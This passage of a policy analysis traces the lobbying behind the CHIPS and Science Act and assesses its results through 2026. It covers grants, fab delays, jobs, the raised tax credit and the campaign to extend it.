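The narrower bill divided SIA's members again. Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments could receive grants for their chip factories and tax credits for the equipment inside them, but AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm would receive neither because they had no factories.

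These designers preferred a version of the FABS Act that McCaul had introduced in the House on 16 March 2022. It extended the credit to spending on chip design, according to ProPublica's *H.R.7104* (2022). SIA supported it too. Fabless companies had considerable influence in the association. Its tax return for 2021 listed Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm as chair and Matt Johnson of Silicon Labs as vice-chair, from two companies neither of which had its own fabs.

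The designers objected on competitive grounds, since Intel also sells processors that compete with AMD's. One person at a company that was considering its position told Reuters that Intel might receive $20 billion in grants and $5 billion to $10 billion in tax credits. "So $30 billion goes to your direct competitor, and you don't get a penny?" the person said (Nellis, 2022, *U.S. chip industry split over CHIPS act benefits to Intel*). Someone at a second company said the bill would benefit "just a few companies".

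The case for a manufacturing-only credit followed from SIA's own figures, which showed that the United States was weak in manufacturing but strong in design. A design credit would therefore have spent public money where the country already led. Neuffer answered that the lead in design was "slipping and not assured". That may justify support for design, but it does not address the cost gap between American and Asian fabs, which was SIA's main argument for the law.

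Several designers considered opposing the bill, but by 18 July the main ones had told SIA that they would not do so over this issue, and AMD supported the bill publicly. SIA had asked for a design credit as late as 15 July. Neuffer's 26 July article for The Hill, *Pass the CHIPS Act to seize America's big semiconductor opportunity* (2022), urged Congress to pass the bill that week and did not mention the design credit. It also gave the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the full cost, $79 billion over ten years. This implies roughly $25 billion for the tax credit, more than twice the estimate for the version in the reconciliation package.

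### The guardrails on China

The White House wanted to stop subsidised companies from expanding in China, since a grant for a fab in Ohio could free a company's own money for one in Dalian or Nanjing. Intel and other manufacturers lobbied Congress to remove the limits, according to The Hill's *Intel hiked lobbying spending by 65 percent amid chip subsidies push*. Several chipmakers had large factories in China, and a company that cannot upgrade a fab will eventually struggle to sell the fab's chips. Some Republicans doubted that the bill was strict enough, and Counterpoint Research expected questions about the recipients' activities in China to complicate its passage.

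Congress kept the guardrails but exempted some production of older chips. Under the act, a company that accepts a grant may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. It may keep running existing plants that make "legacy" chips, and it may add legacy capacity that mainly serves the local market. For logic chips, "legacy" means 28 nanometres or older. The Commerce Department can recover the whole grant from a company that breaks the rule. A similar ten-year rule applies to the tax credit.

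The chipmakers failed to remove the limits, but the exceptions protected much of the business they already had in China. The rules also covered fewer kinds of dealings with China than Cotton's 2020 bill did.

### The opponents and the final votes

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, attacked the bill as a gift to profitable companies. He said Gelsinger's remarks about Europe and Asia "sound like extortion" and predicted that phone and laptop makers would soon ask for "their welfare checks as well". Sanders wanted the government to receive shares or similar rights in return for its money, so that taxpayers would gain if the companies did. Supporters replied that foreign governments were already subsidizing fabs, and that companies would build them in those countries if the United States refused to do the same.

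Free-market groups agreed with Sanders that the bill was corporate welfare, but they objected to the government favouring any industry at all. Heritage Action and the Club for Growth, two conservative campaign groups, urged members of Congress to vote against it. The Congressional Research Service gave their argument some support in its paper, suggesting that more generous tax treatment of research or factory buildings in every industry could also encourage investment. But this would spread the money widely and do less to close the cost gap that SIA described.

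The Senate passed the bill on 27 July by 64 votes to 33. Seventeen Republicans voted for it, and Sanders was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against it. The final text also authorized a broad set of science programmes, which is why the law is called the CHIPS and Science Act.

Hours later, Manchin and Schumer announced that they had agreed on a new reconciliation bill after all. Republicans who had supported the chip bill on the understanding that the larger package had been abandoned felt deceived. Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, opposed the chip bill as costly aid to business at a time of high inflation, and he and the rest of the leadership urged their members to vote no.

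The House passed the bill on 28 July 2022 by 243 votes to 187, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *CHIPS and Science Act with semiconductor tax credit passes Congress* (2022). Twenty-four Republicans voted for it. One Democrat, Sara Jacobs, whose grandfather co-founded Qualcomm, voted present. Biden signed the act on 9 August 2022.

### What the industry spent on lobbying

SIA spent $1,415,000 on lobbying and political activity in 2021, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022). That was about 14% of its total expenses, which rose from $8.9 million in 2020 to $10.1 million in 2021. Some of its members spent more. Truthout's *Communications and Electronics Lobbying Skyrockets Amid Microchip Shortage* (2021) gives lobbying totals for the first nine months of 2021, and The Hill's *Chipmakers doubled lobbying spending in CHIPS Act push* (2022) covers the quarter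 in which the act passed.

| | Period | Reported lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | All of 2021 | $1.4m |
| Samsung | January–September 2021 | $2.9m |
| TSMC | January–September 2021 | $1.7m |
| Texas Instruments | January–September 2021 | Just over $1m |
| Intel | April–June 2022 | Nearly $1.8m |
| Intel | July–September 2022 | $2m |
| Micron | July–September 2022 | $1.3m |

Intel spent about twice as much on lobbying in the third quarter of 2022 as it had a year earlier, and Micron spent 155% more. These increases are good evidence that the bill mattered to both companies.

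The totals are a poor measure of spending on this law, because a company or association reports a single sum for all its federal lobbying in a quarter. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Lobbying Report* (2022), filed that November, lists nine subjects, from immigration to environmental rules. The CHIPS and Science Act appears under eight of them, so the total cannot be divided between the Act and other matters. SIA also reported $370,000 for the first three months of 2023, when the law was already in force (Semiconductor Industry Association (2023)). It had averaged about $354,000 a quarter in 2021, which suggests that much of this spending was routine.

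The figures are also imprecise. Lobbyists round to the nearest $10,000 and need not report very small amounts, as ProPublica's *Federal government incentives for semiconductor manufacturing* explains. Truthout gives Intel's total as $4.9 million for the first nine months of 2021 but only $1 million for the third quarter, which leaves $3.9 million for the first two quarters. At least one of those quarters must have exceeded the $1.8 million that The Hill called Intel's highest ever in mid-2022. Either the two outlets counted differently or one of them made a mistake.

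Lobbying totals may also omit much of a campaign like this one, such as published studies and press work. In 2021, SIA spent $263,000 on advertising and $212,710 on coalitions. Its political action committee, which gives to candidates, spent only $14,000 in the 2022 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Semiconductor Industry Association Pac (Sia Pac)*.

The spending totals don't measure personal connections. Intel's lobbyists included former aides to Schumer, and Micron's had worked for Biden and Pelosi. SIA's outside lobbyists had held senior posts with members of both parties, including the Democrat Hakeem Jeffries and the Republican Cory Gardner, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Semiconductors Industry Association*. Such people can get meetings more easily, but it would be wrong to credit them with the law's passage. The president, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon also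 wanted the law, and the Senate had voted for the $52 billion a year before Intel's spending peaked.

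## What the law provided and how the predictions have fared, 2022 to 2026

The CHIPS and Science Act gave the chip industry $52.7 billion, slightly more than SIA's coalition had requested in 2021, and a tax credit with no cap on its total cost. By 2026 the Commerce Department had promised most of the factory money to companies, but several of the largest fabs were running late. SIA was lobbying Congress again because the tax credit covers only projects that begin construction by 31 December 2026.

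### What Congress enacted

Congress divided the $52.7 billion among five purposes:

- $39 billion for incentives to build, expand or modernise fabs and related plants, including $2 billion for older types of chip;
- $11 billion for research programmes at the Commerce Department;
- $2 billion for the Defense Department;
- $500 million for work with allied governments;
- $200 million for training workers.

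The tax credit is separate from this sum. Section 48D of the tax code originally let a company claim 25% of what it spent on a plant that makes chips or chipmaking equipment. Official estimates first put the cost at $24 billion, but the actual cost depends on how much companies build. About $200 billion of the $280 billion often cited for the whole act was authorized science funding, which agencies could not spend until Congress appropriated it.

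The law provided more than SIA had first sought. SIA's plan of May 2020 called for $37 billion, including $15 billion for factories that would go through the states. The law provided more than twice as much for factories and let the Commerce Department pay companies directly. Research received slightly less than SIA had requested in 2020, with $13 billion for the Commerce and Defense departments against a request of $15 billion to $17 billion. The plan for a fab developed with the government also had a successor in Secure Enclave, a $3 billion programme through which the Pentagon pays Intel to supply advanced chips for national security. SIA did not get a tax credit for chip design, and its manufacturing members had to accept the guardrails on China.

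### Who received the grants

The Commerce Department invited applications in February 2023 but did not announce its first final award until September 2024, 25 months after Biden signed the act. By the end of January 2025 it had promised 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in awards and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The department pays companies as they reach agreed milestones.

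About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips, 20% for leading-edge memory, and 10% for current-generation and older chips. That division fits SIA's argument about dependence on Taiwan much better than its argument about the 2021 shortage, which mainly affected older chips.

Another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements but still had no final award in June 2026. They include Bosch, Microchip Technology and Analog Devices, which make the kinds of chips that carmakers lacked in 2021. The 12 companies' preliminary awards total about $1.6 billion, less than 5% of what the department promised the other 19.

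### Fabs behind schedule

SIA's 2020 model predicted 19 new US fabs by 2030 under a $50 billion programme, ten of them because of the subsidy. The 40 funded projects cannot be compared with that number because some of the money modernises existing plants and some recipients do not make chips. Hemlock Semiconductor, for example, makes purified silicon that other companies turn into wafers, and Amkor packages finished chips.

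Dates are easier to compare. The Congressional Research Service collected these changes to companies' plans:

| Plant | First planned start of production | Revised start | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Wait for federal money |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled workers to install equipment |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, later brought forward to 2027 | Uncertain federal money; then strong demand for AI chips |
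| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, first New York fab | 2028 | Late 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies; environmental review |
| Amkor, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Change of site and larger project |

Intel's and Micron's fabs have slipped to the last year of SIA's forecast, and the Commerce Department does not expect the last funded project to finish until October 2033. SIA had told Congress in 2021 that the money was urgent. Part of the delay came from the programme itself, because Samsung and TSMC were waiting for awards the department had not yet made.

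TSMC wanted to bring specialists from Taiwan to install equipment in Arizona, and the state's council of building unions objected. They settled in December 2023, when TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training programme and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. SIA predicted that 67,000 of the new US chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030, or 58%, would go unfilled. If that is right, some subsidised fabs will fill their posts by hiring from other American employers.

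Residents also objected to environmental and health risks. Micron plans to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands for its New York site. After work began there in January 2026, the company faced lawsuits and demands for legally binding limits on environmental damage. One community organisation wanted Micron to replace the wetlands and protect workers and neighbours from toxic chemicals. In Peoria, Arizona, people living near Amkor's first site feared that industrial chemicals would reach farms and the town's water supply. Amkor moved to another site in the town, though the local government attributed the move to market demand and a larger project.

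In 2024, Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from federal environmental review. The exemption may save time, but it also removes one of the chances residents have to get commitments from a company before construction starts.

### Jobs

The best evidence on jobs comes from *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026), which compared counties before and after the legislation. It estimated that the act had created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the semiconductor industry and another 15,000 to 30,000 in related sectors. The paper's December 2025 version gave a higher range for related sectors, 28,000 to 35,000.

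Two comparisons used quarterly government data on employment by industry and county. Counties that already had semiconductor plants gained about 110 more chip jobs each than counties with other high-tech industries. Counties with fabs gained about 180 more jobs each than counties whose semiconductor plants were not fabs. Construction employment also rose in the affected counties, but the evidence on total employment and local output was mixed.

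This method can attribute the extra growth to the act only if the two groups of counties would otherwise have grown alike. The timing makes that assumption harder to defend. The gains began around June 2021, when the Senate passed USICA, more than a year before the act became law. The economists interpret this as companies hiring in expectation of subsidies. But this was during the chip shortage, when fabs were running near full capacity and had good reason to hire anyway. Comparing fabs with other semiconductor plants removes only the effects that were equal across the industry, and the shortage put particular pressure on fabs.

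Even if the estimate is right, it is well below SIA's forecast. Oxford Economics had predicted 42,000 permanent jobs in the ten extra fabs, and the economists found a little over a third of that number. The shortfall may shrink, because many of the funded fabs have not opened. The gap is larger for the wider economy, where the economists found 30,000 to 45,000 jobs in all and the forecast was an average of 185,000 a year during construction. Those two figures are less comparable, though, because Oxford Economics included induced jobs anywhere in the country, and a comparison between counties will miss many of them.

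The result was still better than sceptics expected. In Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, one of the economists said the gains had surprised the team too, partly because chipmaking relies heavily on machines. He thought security and supply chains had probably mattered more than jobs to the law's supporters.

SIA's claims grew over the same period. In 2025 it said announced projects would "create and support over half-a-million American jobs", according to DQIndia's *SIA welcomes legislation to strengthen US semiconductor manufacturing credit*. That figure depends on companies completing every project.

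### Investment and the US share of capacity

The law looks most successful when measured by announced investment. SIA counted more than $540 billion of private projects in 28 states in 2025 and more than $640 billion by May 2026. Park (2026) reported in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진*, for the Korean news site iNews24, that the total had passed $825 billion by November, from over 160 projects in 30 states.

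These are plans, and companies can change them, as Intel did in Ohio. They also include research, chip design and materials plants, which the tax credit does not cover. SIA and its allies acknowledged this in a footnote to their *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026). Much of the recent increase also has other causes. TSMC and Micron raised their commitments in 2025, when orders for AI chips were growing fast and President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips.

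The US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen to about 10% by 2022, from the 12% that SIA reported for 2020. In May 2024 SIA and BCG published a new forecast, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. They expected US capacity to triple between 2022 and 2032 and the US share to reach 14%, compared with 8% if Congress had not acted. The share would rise by only four points because world capacity would more than double in that time.

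The 2020 study had predicted almost the same share, 13–14%, but by 2030. The newer forecast sets the date two years later and estimates a larger effect from government support, six percentage points instead of three or four. This newer forecast cannot be tested until the fabs open.

SIA and BCG were more optimistic about logic chips below 10 nanometres and expected the US share to rise from zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032. TSMC's first Arizona fab has begun making such chips, so the country no longer depends entirely on imports for them. This is probably the clearest gain so far in the kind of security SIA argued for in 2021. Reaching 28% depends on a few very large fabs, including the one Intel has postponed to 2030.

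### What companies would have built anyway

TSMC, Intel and Samsung received two-thirds of the awards and loans, about $24 billion of $36 billion. All three had announced major American fabs before Congress passed the law, though their awards also cover later projects, such as the second Arizona fab that TSMC announced in December 2022.

That does not prove the money was wasted, because some companies, including TSMC, announced their plans in the hope of a subsidy. GlobalFoundries announced a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, but local media reported six months later that it was waiting for the law before submitting construction plans. The early hiring that Erten and her colleagues found also suggests that some companies acted because they expected a subsidy.

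Demand affected the schedules of Intel's Ohio fab and TSMC's second Arizona fab more than the subsidy did. Intel postponed its fab despite an award of $7.9 billion because it lacked customers, while TSMC brought its fab forward because its customers wanted more AI chips. But demand alone does not explain why TSMC chose Arizona over Taiwan, and SIA had sought a subsidy because of the cost gap between the two places.

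Because the Commerce Department negotiated each grant, it could at least try to fund only fabs that companies would not otherwise have built, as the 2020 model assumed. The tax credit goes to every qualifying project, whether or not the company would have built it anyway.

### President Trump, Intel and the 35% credit

Trump attacked the law in a speech to Congress on 4 March 2025. He said companies took the money and "don't spend" it. That claim fits the grants poorly, since the Commerce Department reimburses companies after they have invested and reached a milestone. He also argued that tariffs would bring fabs to the country more effectively, and urged Congress to "get rid of" the act and use the remaining money to reduce debt.

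The Trump administration kept the programme but sought new terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that a grant worth "4% or less" of a project seemed more appropriate. TSMC's and Micron's awards fell below that level because the companies promised to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million. Samsung's award was still worth nearly 13% of its planned investment. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or cut.

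In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in return for 9.9% of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. Sanders had asked for something similar in 2022. But the deal also released Intel from the construction milestones in its original award, which were the government's main means of making sure that this money produced fabs.

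Congress's 2025 reconciliation law raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% for property that companies put into service after 31 December 2025 (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). The higher rate applies regardless of when a company decided to build. A company that began a fab in 2023 therefore earns 35% on equipment it starts using there in 2026, although the extra ten points cannot have influenced its decision to build.

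The new rate also looks high by SIA's own earlier figures. In the 2020 study, an advanced logic fab cost about $20 billion to build and equip, and $5.5 billion in aid would have made it as cheap as one in Taiwan or South Korea over ten years. If all $20 billion qualified, a 25% credit would be worth $5 billion and a 35% credit $7 billion, before any grant. The comparison is rough because costs have changed since 2020 and some spending does not qualify, but it suggests that the credit alone now covers most or all of the cost gap SIA originally asked Congress to close.

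### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips became scarce and expensive in 2026 because companies building AI data centres were buying so many. *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Apple raised the prices of several devices and that carmakers faced much higher costs for memory. SIA had used the 2021 shortage to argue for new American fabs, so readers may reasonably ask why the subsidies did not prevent this one.

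The simplest answer is that little of the subsidised memory capacity existed yet. Micron does not expect to open its first New York fab until late 2030. SK hynix, which received an award of up to $958 million, has broken ground on its AI memory plant in Indiana. The shortage is therefore weak evidence on whether these plants would help once running, but it confirms that a law passed in 2022 could not protect buyers from a surge in demand four years later.

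More fabs might not have helped every buyer. Data centres especially want high-bandwidth memory, which stacks up to a dozen memory chips in one device. Chipmakers have good reason to serve the customers who pay most, as carmakers found in 2021. SEMI told the White House in July that the industry expected to expand memory capacity by 19% a year, and it opposed government measures that would affect prices or capacity decisions.

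### The campaign to extend the tax credit

ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) called the credit even more important than the grants and urged Congress to expand it to cover chip design. SIA also wanted the credit renewed and broadened to include design, and it called for renewal in its 2025 policy agenda. The STAR Act, a 2025 House bill, would have kept the credit for ten more years and added design and research. Congress instead raised the rate and left the deadline unchanged.

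In May 2026, SIA and 17 other business groups, from industries including cloud computing, defence and medical technology, asked congressional leaders to extend the credit and cover design (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*, 2026). The design request again gave fabless companies, which had failed to obtain a design credit in 2022, a reason to support a campaign for their competitors' factories. In July, SEMI lobbied for a multi-year extension and for the credit to cover materials, chemicals and gases as well, which would benefit its own members.

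The campaign had influential supporters in the Senate. On 5 August Crapo and Wyden, the sponsors of the original FABS Act, issued a joint statement supporting an extension. Crapo now chaired the Finance Committee, which handles tax bills, and Wyden was its senior Democrat. On 19 November Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S.5809, which would extend the construction deadline by five years. Samsung's main American fabs are in Texas, which Cornyn represents, and TSMC's are in Arizona. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Cornyn presented the bill as a way to "outcompete China".

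SIA called on 21 November for Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. Three days later Gelsinger, who had left Intel, went further and asked for an extension to 2032. Park reports that he argued companies need years to choose a site, obtain permits and build, so a lasting credit would attract more new investment than a short-lived credit at a high rate. He also disagreed with Trump's view of tariffs, arguing that tariffs and the credit can't replace each other because a tariff gives a company a reason to build in the United States, while the credit makes the project affordable.

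The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the credit to end. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, described it as a subsidy for data centres and the AI industry that Congress could stop by letting Section 48D expire. The credit lowers the cost of making the chips that data centres buy, though it does not pay for the data centres themselves. Those buyers are now among the chip industry's richest customers. OpenAI had asked the government to extend the credit to AI infrastructure, a request attacked in a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*.

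Cato's case is stronger in 2026 than it would have been in 2022. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier, which gives chipmakers a strong reason to expand. SIA can reply that high demand encourages them to build somewhere, but not necessarily in the United States. They disagree about how much of the new American capacity would move abroad without the credit, and neither the announced totals nor the jobs estimates show how much would.

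The credit's deadline applies to the start of work, so fabs already under construction would keep the credit if it expired. Letting it expire would immediately affect projects that have been planned but not begun, and would give companies a reason to start work before the new year.

S.5809 was before the Finance Committee in late November, and Congress had not passed it by early December. The bill lapses if it is still pending when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. SIA's best chance was probably a larger bill, as it had been with the defence act of 2020. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a procedural step on 3 December towards a year-end package of temporary government funding, the annual defence bill and a farm bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text.
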